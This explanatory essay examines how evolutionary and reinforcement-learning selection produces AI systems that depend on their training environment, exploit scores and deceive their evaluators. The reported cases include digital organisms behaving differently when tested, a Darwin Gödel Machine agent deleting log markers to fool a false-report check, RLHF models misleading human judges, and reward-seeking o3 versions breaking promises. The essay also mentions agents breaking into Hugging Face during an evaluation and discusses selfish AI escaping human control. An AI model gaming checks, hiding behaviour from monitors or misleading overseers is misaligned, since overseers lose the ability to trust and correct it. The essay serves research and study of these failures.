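An environment with almost no human content is easy to build. John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, describes one at Harvard's Kempner Institute. It is a grid of squares with food, water and thousands of small agents. Agents that gather more leave more offspring, and the researchers set no goal or reward. Where food lay far from water, agents with good sensors evolved to make long journeys between them. Sensor quality also affected whether agents evolved the ability to attack a rival and take what was on its square. Nothing in the grid resembles a request or a promise, so selection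 could not favour agents that respond well to one. But nobody has tried putting these agents to work among people, so we can't tell from them whether the third step holds.

### Thompson's circuit

The classic case of an evolved system that depends on its surroundings is the electronic circuit in Thompson (1996), *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. Thompson ran an evolutionary algorithm on a real chip made of small logic cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had only 100 cells, each of which reacts within a few nanoseconds, and no clock to time the tones, so many people thought the task was impossible.

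Each of the 50 candidates was a string of 1,800 bits that set the chip's wiring. The computer loaded each candidate onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the output. Fitness rose with the difference between the average outputs for the two tones. The best of the first 50 candidates put out a constant 5 volts whichever tone was played. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit made no visible mistakes. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

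To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson held the outputs of cells constant, one cell at a time, and kept each change that didn't harm its performance. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, but holding them constant still made the circuit perform worse, in one case severely. Thompson suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

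A human designer would avoid such effects because the manufacturer doesn't guarantee them. The fitness function measured only the output of one chip, so it didn't penalize circuits that used them. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, Thompson's work showed that chips of the same model differ physically, and engineers now use such differences to give each chip its own identity. A circuit that relies on these differences isn't guaranteed to work on another chip.

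Temperature can have a similar effect. Tech Briefs describes a simple logic gate that researchers evolved at 27°C. The gate gave a false signal that grew as the temperature rose to 180°C, so they evolved a second gate for 180°C.

These are true cases of evolution, and the systems do depend on their environment, but the dependence is on physics, not people. Thompson's *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems* proposes a remedy that needs no human judge: making fault tolerance part of the task. Suppose circuit A scores 10 on one chip and 2 on another, while circuit B scores 8 and 7. A search that tests only on the first chip keeps A, while one that uses each circuit's worst score keeps B. Evolved hardware has had little commercial success, and Elektor finds no mainstream use of it so far.

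### From simulation to hardware

Thompson could test every candidate on real hardware. Robots are slower to test and can break, so most evolved controllers are developed in a simulator. Engineers call the mismatch between simulation and reality the *reality gap*. If a simulator gives the floor slightly too much grip, a walker that pushes off hard will score well there but slip on a real floor. By then, selection will have discarded a slower walker that would have stayed upright.

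In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from differences between the environment where a system evolves and the one where it is used. They give no failure rates to support this forecast, and explain that such rates are hard to measure because a researcher needs a robot, a simulation of it and a physical copy of the simulated surroundings. For POET, which keeps inventing obstacle courses, someone would have to build each course by hand. As an easier substitute, they suggest evolving the walkers in one simulator and testing them in a more realistic one, or in the same one with its physical constants changed.

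Evolved designs do sometimes work outside the environment that selected them. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, names an evolved satellite antenna as perhaps the most famous real-world success of evolutionary algorithms. He also describes how the biologist John Long's team avoided simulation by evolving the tails of three swimming robots in a water tank. The team made each new tail by hand from gelatine and tried only about 30 over ten generations.

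The usual compromise is to randomise the simulation. The program changes the friction, weights and delays from run to run, so a controller has to cope with a range of them to score well. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) cites robotics research going back to 1997 in which this helped. The method works when the real value lies within the range, so it deals well with uncertainty about friction but doesn't help with anything the designer forgot to vary.

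### Cooperating with copies and with people

Human behaviour is harder to randomise than friction. The best evidence for the third step comes from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, for which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, dish it up and serve it for 20 points. They share the score, so they have to divide the work and stay out of each other's way.

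Some agents learned by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Others learned by population-based training, which Carroll and colleagues call an evolutionary algorithm. It trains agents in pairs, then replaces the worst with copies of the best and mutates the copies' training settings. A third kind practised with a model of human play, which the researchers trained on half of the roughly 16 games they had recorded between people in each kitchen.

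The first two kinds of agent did very well when paired with agents like themselves and far worse with a separate model of human play, trained on the other half of the data. The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents that had trained with a human model scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best of the others in the remaining two. Their overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues think people narrowed the gap by working out the inflexible agents' goals and adapting to them.

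In one kitchen with two pots, agents trained through self-play used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while their human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

Self-play had produced excellent players of Go and other competitive games without this problem. Carroll and colleagues use two small examples to show why wrongly expecting the other player to be perfect is harmless in a competitive game but harmful in a cooperative one. In the competitive game, the agent expects a perfect opponent and picks the move that guarantees it 3 points. If the opponent blunders, it gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent expects a perfect partner and picks the move that leads to 8 points. If the partner blunders, both get 1, the worst result available.

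Only the population-trained agents had evolved in any sense, but the self-play agents, which learned by reinforcement learning without a population, failed in much the same way. The cause therefore seems to be training with the wrong partners rather than anything specific to evolution.

### Go programs and unusual play

Training by competition doesn't fully protect a system either. KataGo, the Go program that lost 97 per cent of its games to an attacking program, had learned by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attack worked even when KataGo was allowed ten million steps of search per move. One of the researchers learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

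The attack leads KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo treats the ring as safe for too long, and the attacker captures it. Amateurs easily see the danger and beat the attacking program.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. KataGo's developer had already added the first, practice games that start from such ring positions. Tseng and colleagues added the other two themselves. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns to improve over nine rounds, and in the other, a Go program used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. KataGo is superhuman from about 64 search steps, which measure how much the defending program explores before it moves.

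| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More such practice (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same version | A different ring | 512 | 81% |
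| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The different ring won 81 per cent of games at 512 steps but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Each defended program still lost to slight variations on the attacks it had learned to resist, although these variations look like the same trick to a human player. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games needed less than 5 per cent of the computing that had gone into the defender.

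Since a new type of network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only faces opponents that play as it does may never see the positions that expose its flaws. They did not test this directly, and the type of network may still matter somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) combines the older type of network with a transformer, which cut the attack's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent in tests on ring positions.

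KataGo learns by gradient descent, so this case resembles evolution only in that the program's own games decided what it learned. It also fits the brittleness argument imperfectly, because the rules, the board and the aim were the same in training and in the lost games, and no human convention was missing. A program found the weakness. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation, a quality-diversity search that collects many different situations in which a trained agent plays badly. Automated search can therefore help find gaps in the selection environment, at least in a game with exact rules.

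### Varied partners

If bad partners cause the trouble, better ones might cure it. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to provide them for Overcooked without recording anyone. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start, and saved each one untrained, half-trained and finished.
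2. They froze these partners and trained a new agent to do well with all of them.

The different starts produce partners with different habits. When two cooks meet in a corridor, some of the 32 partners go left and others go right, so the new agent has to watch what its partner does. The saved copies provide partners with different levels of skill. The average number of soups delivered per game shows that this variety in skill mattered a great deal.

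| Test partner | All saved copies | Finished agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New, mostly skilled agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The researchers then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mixture of agents. Teams with the new agent delivered the most soup, and people preferred it to every alternative, including an agent trained with a model of human play. That last comparison is limited evidence against using human data, because the model had learned from half of the recordings of five games per kitchen. An agent trained with a better record of how people play might have won.

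*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) deliberately created variety by training partners to have incompatible conventions. In a test with 25 people, its agent was the only one with a higher average score than an expert human partner, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

Training partners can vary and still all have the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves, so every partner trained on the score learns to make onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts on tomato soup, an agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play spoils it. Training more partners from different random starts would not help, because the score would still favor onion soup. Strouse and colleagues had warned that Fictitious Co-Play may produce poor partners when the score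 doesn't match how people approach a task.

### Varied environments

Carroll and colleagues wondered whether agents that had to work in any kitchen would have to learn more general ways of cooperating. Six years later, Jha and colleagues tested this by training each agent only with itself, but in a new kitchen every time, using a generator that can make about 10¹⁷ solvable layouts.

Agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero on 100 new kitchens, even if they had practised with varied partners. They had learned movements that worked in only one floor plan, such as walking to the third square from the left. Agents trained in many kitchens coped with both new layouts and new partners.

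Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play in two of the original kitchens, which their agents had not seen in training. Their agents scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play, which had trained in those kitchens, but lower than E3T, another specialist. People still rated the many-kitchen agents as the better partners, and these agents bumped into them least. Jha and colleagues think that keeping out of the way is a norm that helps in nearly every kitchen, so an agent can learn it without training with people.

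Training in varied layouts doesn't always teach agents to coordinate with new partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested a simpler game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained with copies of themselves in many layouts did well in new layouts with familiar partners. When the partner was also new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied partners in varied layouts. With two goals, agents can form a private convention about which to choose, and changing the layout doesn't break it.

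The combined method also did best with people. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that 73 people played Overcooked with six types of agent and scored highest with the combined type in both kitchens tested. Jha and colleagues had earlier tried to combine the two kinds of variety without success. Zhang and colleagues added a second task, predicting what will happen next, which an agent can't do well without anticipating its partner. Agents without the prediction task did clearly worse with unfamiliar partners.

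### Where the human structure comes from

These results refute the strongest version of the brittleness argument. Agents trained without human partners or human data worked well with people, even though no one had selected them for how they behaved toward others.

People still made many of the decisions that shaped the agents' world, including the game and its scoring. The generator of Jha and colleagues takes its walls from the five kitchens that earlier researchers designed by hand, and ensures that every layout can be solved. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the pool of partners by hand takes time and may introduce the researchers' own biases. They used no human data in training, but when they chose which agents to try with people, one of the test partners that guided them was a model of human play based on human data.

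An agent can learn some of what it may need to know about people from the task itself. Anyone who shares a narrow kitchen has to avoid collisions, for example, and an agent will learn this from enough practice with varied partners and layouts. Other facts about people, such as a dislike of onions, aren't part of the task. The agent won't learn these however varied the layouts are, unless a designer who already knows them puts them in.

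Pretraining on human data supplies many such facts at once. Carroll and colleagues did this on a small scale with their recorded games. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine do it on a far larger scale, because the language models that write their candidates have learned from human code and text. Their evolved programs therefore start out with human conventions, unlike Thompson's random bit strings. But selection may not preserve those conventions. If the score doesn't measure readability, mutations that make the code unreadable aren't penalized and can accumulate over a long run.

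All of these remedies build human knowledge into the environment, the partners or the starting material, so there is less need for people to judge each candidate. Someone still has to notice what is missing, but that is much less work than breeding by hand, and it has been enough for a task as confined as making soup.

### Human selection has gaps too

The first step of the argument also applies to human selection, because people can select only for what they see. Thompson kept an oscilloscope attached to his chip throughout the run. Someone choosing circuits by watching its screen would have kept the same ones as the algorithm, because a circuit that relies on stray coupling looks the same on the screen as one that doesn't.

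Training on human behaviour leaves similar gaps. Carroll and colleagues also tested a program that planned its best moves using one model of human play. When they paired it with a second model, trained on other games in the same kitchens, the planner got stuck in loops. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes similar failures when people played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. If a player did something unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters, even the agents trained with human data could end up standing in a corner or picking up and putting down the same onion. The human data came from eight or so games per kitchen, which is a small sample of what people might do.

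A person has an advantage over a fixed test because they can change what they look for. When Thompson was working out which cells mattered, his automatic test missed damage that was very slight for each cell but added up, so he watched the screen for several minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes. A human breeder who sees a robot freeze when it sees two plates can start testing for that in the next generation. This works only for failures that show up while someone is watching.

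### Drives that outlive their purpose

So far nothing has gone worse than cold soup. To do serious harm, a system would have to stay competent in its new surroundings while pursuing something that no longer makes sense there. Ecoffet and colleagues explain how evolution could produce such a system by distinguishing three levels:

- The *ideal objective* is what the researcher really wants, for example a helpful general intelligence that harms nobody.
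- The *explicit incentives* are what the search actually rewards. In open-ended search these are often only a guess about what might lead to the ideal, such as letting agents compete to survive and reproduce.
- The *agent incentives* are the drives that the resulting agents come to have, if they are able to learn and pursue goals of their own.

Hunger shows how an evolved drive can stop serving the ends it was selected for. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and people developed an appetite that helped with both when food was scarce. In rich countries, obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does. The drive is as strong as ever and people are very good at satisfying it, but they no longer live in the environment that made it useful.

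An evolved AI could be in the same position. Suppose agents evolve in a world where computing time is scarce and those that hoard it leave more copies of themselves. On a company's servers, the same habit would take resources from everyone else, and the agents' competence would make the harm worse. This account is coherent, but the evidence for it is the history of one species. Ecoffet and colleagues report no experiment in which an evolved agent's drives caused such harm, and they call for research on how predictable such outcomes are.

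They also don't think the gap between levels is always bad. Evolution selected only for persistence, yet people use the capacity to reason that it produced to question their own desires, use birth control and care about justice. Much of what people value would disappear if they tried to maximise their number of descendants. An engineer who wants a beneficial general intelligence might therefore hope that its drives will diverge from the incentives that produced it, but nobody knows how to predict the direction in which they will diverge.

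Animal breeding offers some encouragement that evolved systems can be adapted to life with people. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that breeders turned wolves into dogs, and that foxes became tame within 30 generations of selection for tameness. The fox breeders selected for the trait they cared about, conduct towards humans, whereas "killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production. This suggests evolving a system without people and then breeding it for good behaviour among them. Chatbot developers do something comparable when they train a model on a huge body of text and then adjust it to people's ratings. But their model has already learned human conventions from the text, whereas an agent from a world of food, water and rivals would have to learn them from the beginning.

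## How automated tests and human judges are deceived

Selecting AI systems for good behaviour works only if the evaluator can tell good behaviour from a convincing imitation. Every evaluator, whether a formula, a simulator or a person, misjudges some candidates. Selection favours the candidates that the evaluator overrates, as it does with a preference model, and the problem grows with the number of candidates.

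### Selecting the errors in a score

A candidate's score can be modeled as its true quality plus an error. In this example, quality has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 10 points across candidates, and the error has one of 20. Both follow bell curves, they are independent, and the error averages zero. The search keeps only the top scorer. The table shows what it gets on average, in points above the average candidate.

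| Candidates | Top score | True quality of the top scorer | Error in its score | Quality of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 | 11 | 45 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 72 | 14 | 58 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 109 | 22 | 87 | 49 |

Error makes up four-fifths of the winner's lead in every row, because the variance of the error (20² = 400) is four-fifths of the variance of the score (400 + 100). Someone who checked randomly chosen candidates would find their scores right on average, even though the winner of the largest search scores 87 points too high.

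Checking the scores group by group doesn't solve this either. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026), a mathematical analysis of ranking systems, divides the average error among survivors into three parts: the average error of all candidates, the effect of keeping more candidates from some groups than others, and the effect of selection within each group. If the scores are right on average in every group, the first two parts are zero, but the third remains.

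In the table, a larger search at least finds a better candidate, but that depends on the bell curves. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits a loophole to score 200 points above average without doing any of the task. A search through 100 candidates has a 1 per cent chance of containing one. A search through a million contains about 100, and one of them wins. The larger search then gives the worse result, and an evolutionary search would breed from that winner.

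### Creatures that fell over and programs that cheated

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers for first-hand accounts of evolutionary experiments that had surprised them. They received 90 submissions and published 32 in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They think the most common surprise is a gap between what a researcher meant to select and what the fitness function selected.

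In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks and scored them by their average ground speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or snake-like movement, but he got tall, rigid creatures that toppled over and picked up speed as they fell. Other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics. Some swam impossibly fast by twitching small body parts, because the simulator calculated movement in steps and its errors for rapid motion added up to give them extra energy. Some jumped by knocking two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered a bug that threw them into the air.

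Nick Cheney and colleagues later found a similar flaw in their simulator for soft robots. To save computing time, it used longer time steps for small bodies. Selection shrank the robots to a few cells, which sank into the floor between steps. The simulator pushed them out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate across the ground.

A score can reveal little about the behaviour that earned it, as Peter Krcah found when he evolved creatures to jump. He first rewarded the height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures became motionless towers. He then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better. The scores suggested excellent jumping, but when Krcah watched these creatures, he saw that each had a heavy head on a long pole. It kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot high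 into the air without jumping.

Evolved programs can also pass tests without doing the intended task. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software and scores each repair by the number of tests it passes. Given a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the test compared each program's output with answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which the test gave it and every other candidate perfect scores. The researchers found the cause when they inspected the programs by hand.

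Researchers often inspected a result because its score was too good. Robert Feldt evolved a controller for braking aircraft on a carrier and got nearly perfect results almost immediately. He suspected the simulator and found that enormous forces exceeded the largest number it could store, so it recorded them as zero. In other cases the score raised no suspicion. Marc Schoenauer was delighted with some high-scoring maps of underground rock until a geologist said nobody with the slightest experience could accept them.

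A person noticed the trick in each of these cases, but researchers can't report tricks that nobody noticed, so their stories can't show how often tricks go undetected. The stories do show that once people know about a trick, they needn't keep looking for it. Sims changed his simulation so that creatures settled before scoring began, a rule the program could enforce by itself. But repairs can take several attempts. When a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put every atom at the same point, physicists corrected their model. The next run broke a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

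Correcting the score may not be enough to stop agents from exploiting a shortcut. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes agents that earned reward for keeping simulated needs satisfied. When they had a low-effort action that reset those needs, they learned to use it and stopped solving their task. Solving the task would have earned the most reward, but the shortcut was easier to learn.

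### Passing a test by behaving differently in it

Charles Ofria's digital organisms, also in Lehman and colleagues' collection, got past a test designed to remove them. The organisms were small programs that copied themselves, and those that performed certain tasks ran faster and left more copies. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with frequent mutations, so he tried to stop them from getting faster. After each mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

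Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test and copied quickly outside it. This required no intent, because the test deleted every mutant that copied quickly during testing and left the fast mutants that stopped copying there.

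Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the ordinary one. That helped, but copying speeds kept rising because the organisms had begun to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half of the time has an even chance of looking slow in the test, and it still benefits from the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each family line and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. The program could do this unaided, but a person first had to notice that the rising speeds made no sense and work out why.

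A more recent example comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of coding agents that edit their own code. The agents' language models sometimes generated reports of passing software tests that had never been run. The researchers tried to evolve agents that did this less often. Their check relied on markers that a tool adds to the log when it runs, and they hid the checking code from the agents. One agent scored highly by removing the markers, which stopped the check from detecting false reports but left the underlying problem in place.

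The trick was visible in the agent's code but not in the score. *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an archive that preserves every modification for people to review. This safeguard works only if people can understand the code, and the paper warns that repeated self-modification could make it harder to interpret.

### Answers that convince people

People can catch absurd results that a test accepts, but selection can also produce errors that look right to people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in two language models, before and after training on scores meant to imitate human approval. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

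Wen and colleagues hired 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. The programmers had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers knew the correct answers and paid more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the training score | Change in human approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
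|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; chatbot users' choices | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions; people's ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs; two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. In the second row, people did worse than chance. The question-answering model learned to select evidence misleadingly or invent it, and to argue consistently for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

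The time limit matters a great deal. Groups of three to five people working with no time limit supplied the correct answers to the reading questions, so people could find the truth given enough time. The models were also small by current standards. But Wen and colleagues had not told the models to mislead anyone, and the judges had strong reasons to be careful.

The researchers also tried an automated lie detector, a *probe* that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a certain trigger, but it did no better than chance on these models.

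Training can also make a model defer to people even when nobody rewards deference. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half of the training hints were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests.

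They explain this with the Price equation, which MacCallum and colleagues had used on the DarwinTunes audio loops. Give each answer a trait score s, here 1 if it follows the hint and 0 if it doesn't. Write w for the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. An answer that follows the hint does so regardless of which version of the model wrote it, so the transmission part is zero and only selection remains:

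change in the trait = Cov(w, s)

Suppose half of the answers follow the hint, and one training step multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8. The covariance between following the hint and this multiplier is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so hint-following rises from 50 to 60 per cent. This can happen even if the reward does not check whether an answer follows the hint. Answers that follow it tend to score higher, because a hint that is right half of the time is much better than a guess among four options.

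### What each judge misses and what checking costs

An automated test misses whatever its designer forgot to measure. One evolved lens design met every formal requirement and was twice as good as the best previous solutions, but it contained a lens more than 20 metres thick because nobody had thought to set a limit. A person would have rejected it immediately, even without a rule against it. But people miss errors that take longer to find than the time they have. A test that covers those errors will find them in every candidate that has them, and a persuasive argument can't change the result.

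Combining the two therefore makes sense if they have different weaknesses. Suppose a test accepts 10 per cent of faulty candidates and a person accepts 20 per cent. If candidates must pass both and the mistakes are independent, 2 per cent of the faulty ones get through. If everything that fools the test also fools the person, the figure is still 10 per cent.

Wen and colleagues' programming experiment was close to that second case. The researchers had observed that people judging a program typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed both these tests and the ones people wrote themselves. If a search already selects for passing simple tests, human judges need to check programs in another way, such as by trying large or unusual inputs.

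Human review takes too long to cover every candidate in a large search. Reviewing a million candidates for three minutes each would take 50,000 hours, and Wen and colleagues' results show how poor a three-minute judgement can be. In 20 hours, a reviewer can spend three minutes on each of 400 candidates or an hour on each of the 20 highest scorers. The second option is usually better, because selection concentrates the errors among the highest scorers. Even so, in a long evolutionary search, a candidate that nobody inspected may already have thousands of descendants by the time someone studies the final winner.

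### Models that work for the grader

A circuit or a simulated creature can exploit a test without representing it, but a language model may recognize that something is grading it and try to work out what it rewards. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

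In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, in which OpenAI's leadership and the grader wanted different things. In one set, the leadership valued honesty and the grader rewarded finishing the task. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that ignores the grader shouldn't break more promises just because it believes the grader rewards doing so.

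They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to follow more closely the programming style that the grader supposedly preferred, though the strength of this trend varied. Their responses to disagreements that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

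Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points. These experiments used reinforcement learning, not evolution, and OpenAI never released the version of o3 that the figures describe. But both methods reinforce whatever scores well, and the late version had learned something more general than a trick for one test.

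The problem has already occurred outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Newer models cheat less on at least one benchmark. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security company Gray Swan gave models 25 scenarios in which they could cheat. The cheating rate was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and above 10 per cent for several models from other companies. Even at a rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent that had a thousand such chances would cheat about eight times.

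A model that recognises a test and behaves so as to please its grader could also get a low rate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is a surprising exception to the pattern in Ofria's organisms, which behaved better in the test than outside it. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models even though the rates were misleading.

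### Why variety alone is not enough

The Overcooked agents learned to work with strangers by training in varied kitchens with varied partners, which suggests that enough variety might also make selection safe. Variety does remove shortcuts that depend on an accidental feature of the tests. In another of Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes, neural networks had to learn which foods were poisonous. Food and poison always alternated, so networks evolved that ignored what they were offered and ate every other item. Putting the items in random order solved the problem.

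Pleasing the grader differs from other shortcuts because it works wherever there is a grader. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model has 10,000 practice attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be rewarded every time. If they are spread evenly across 1,000 environments, each local trick can be rewarded at most ten times, while a habit of asking what the grader will check can be rewarded in all 10,000 attempts.

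*Physics of RL* works through the idea in a simplified model. In each environment,

average reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

where p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, S is the average reward of those attempts and L is the average reward of the rest. If S is 0.6 and L is 0.4, training increases p. Training also raises L as the model learns how to do each task directly. With few environments, L can catch up while p is still small. With many, L rises slowly because direct skills barely carry over from one environment to the next, but the habit of reasoning about reward does. The rarer that habit is at the start, the more environments it needs in order to take over.

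This conclusion depends on assuming that reasoning about reward transfers well and gives an early advantage. Useful general skills such as arithmetic also transfer, so variety should favour them too. The model's author acknowledges that its assumptions may be unrealistic, but the simplified model does undermine the idea that adding environments can only make a system safer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. This should help researchers test such arguments.

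Højmark and colleagues give another reason for doubt, which doesn't depend on this model. The usual remedy for a shortcut is to add cases in which it scores badly, such as the random order used against the alternating eaters. But if a reward-seeking model correctly predicts what its grader will reward, it scores well in every new case, including those in which the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, so training has nothing to penalise. Varying the graders as well might make it harder to predict what they reward, but a capable enough model could learn to recognise each grader.

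Ofria solved the problem only when he stopped relying on a separate test and instead tracked how fast the organisms copied themselves over generations. The equivalent for an AI system is to monitor it in real use. This can reveal failures that don't occur in any test environment, but only after the system has been deployed.

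## Human control over which AI systems reproduce

A fault that appears only after release does less damage if people can still stop the faulty system from reproducing. Cattle breeders can do this with a dangerous bull by keeping it from breeding, even if it has already injured someone. Researchers disagree about whether people have comparable power over AI systems, and whether they can keep it as companies compete and the systems become more capable.

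### Competition and selfish AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) bases the pessimistic case on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how many descendants they leave, and the descendants must inherit them. AI development appears to meet all three, since many AI systems exist, companies copy the designs that work best, and each new version retains much of the old one.

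Natural selection tends to favour selfishness, even if nobody designs it in. Hendrycks uses the word to mean pursuing one's own interests with little regard for humans. In a hypothetical story, some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options and occasionally profits from them, so other companies copy it. Human reviewers check the agents' work at first, but after months with nothing to correct, companies drop the reviews to save effort. Eventually the agents help develop their own successors, and people lose influence over the next generation as well. One careful developer can't prevent this, because less careful ones will outcompete it.

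A small reproductive advantage can make rule-breaking agents the majority if it lasts. Suppose they make up 1 per cent of all agents and leave 5 per cent more copies per generation than the rest. The ratio of rule-breakers to others then rises from 1/99 to 1.05¹⁰⁰/99 ≈ 1.33 after 100 generations, which makes them 57 per cent of the total. If customers and regulators also remove 10 per cent of the rule-breakers in each generation, the ratio is instead multiplied by 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 each time, and their share shrinks. The break-even removal rate is just under 5 per cent. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they don't determine which kind of agent wins. The outcome depends on how much competition rewards rule-breaking and how often people catch it.

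### The comparison with domesticated animals

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions apply to dogs as much as to wolves, because breeding also involves variation, inheritance and unequal numbers of offspring. But the tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses the parents. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing dogs that attacked people or preventing them from breeding.

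On this view, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems have so far been domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich add that AI engineers borrow freely from rival systems and make large, planned changes, whereas in typical biological evolution most organisms evolve in small steps within a family line.

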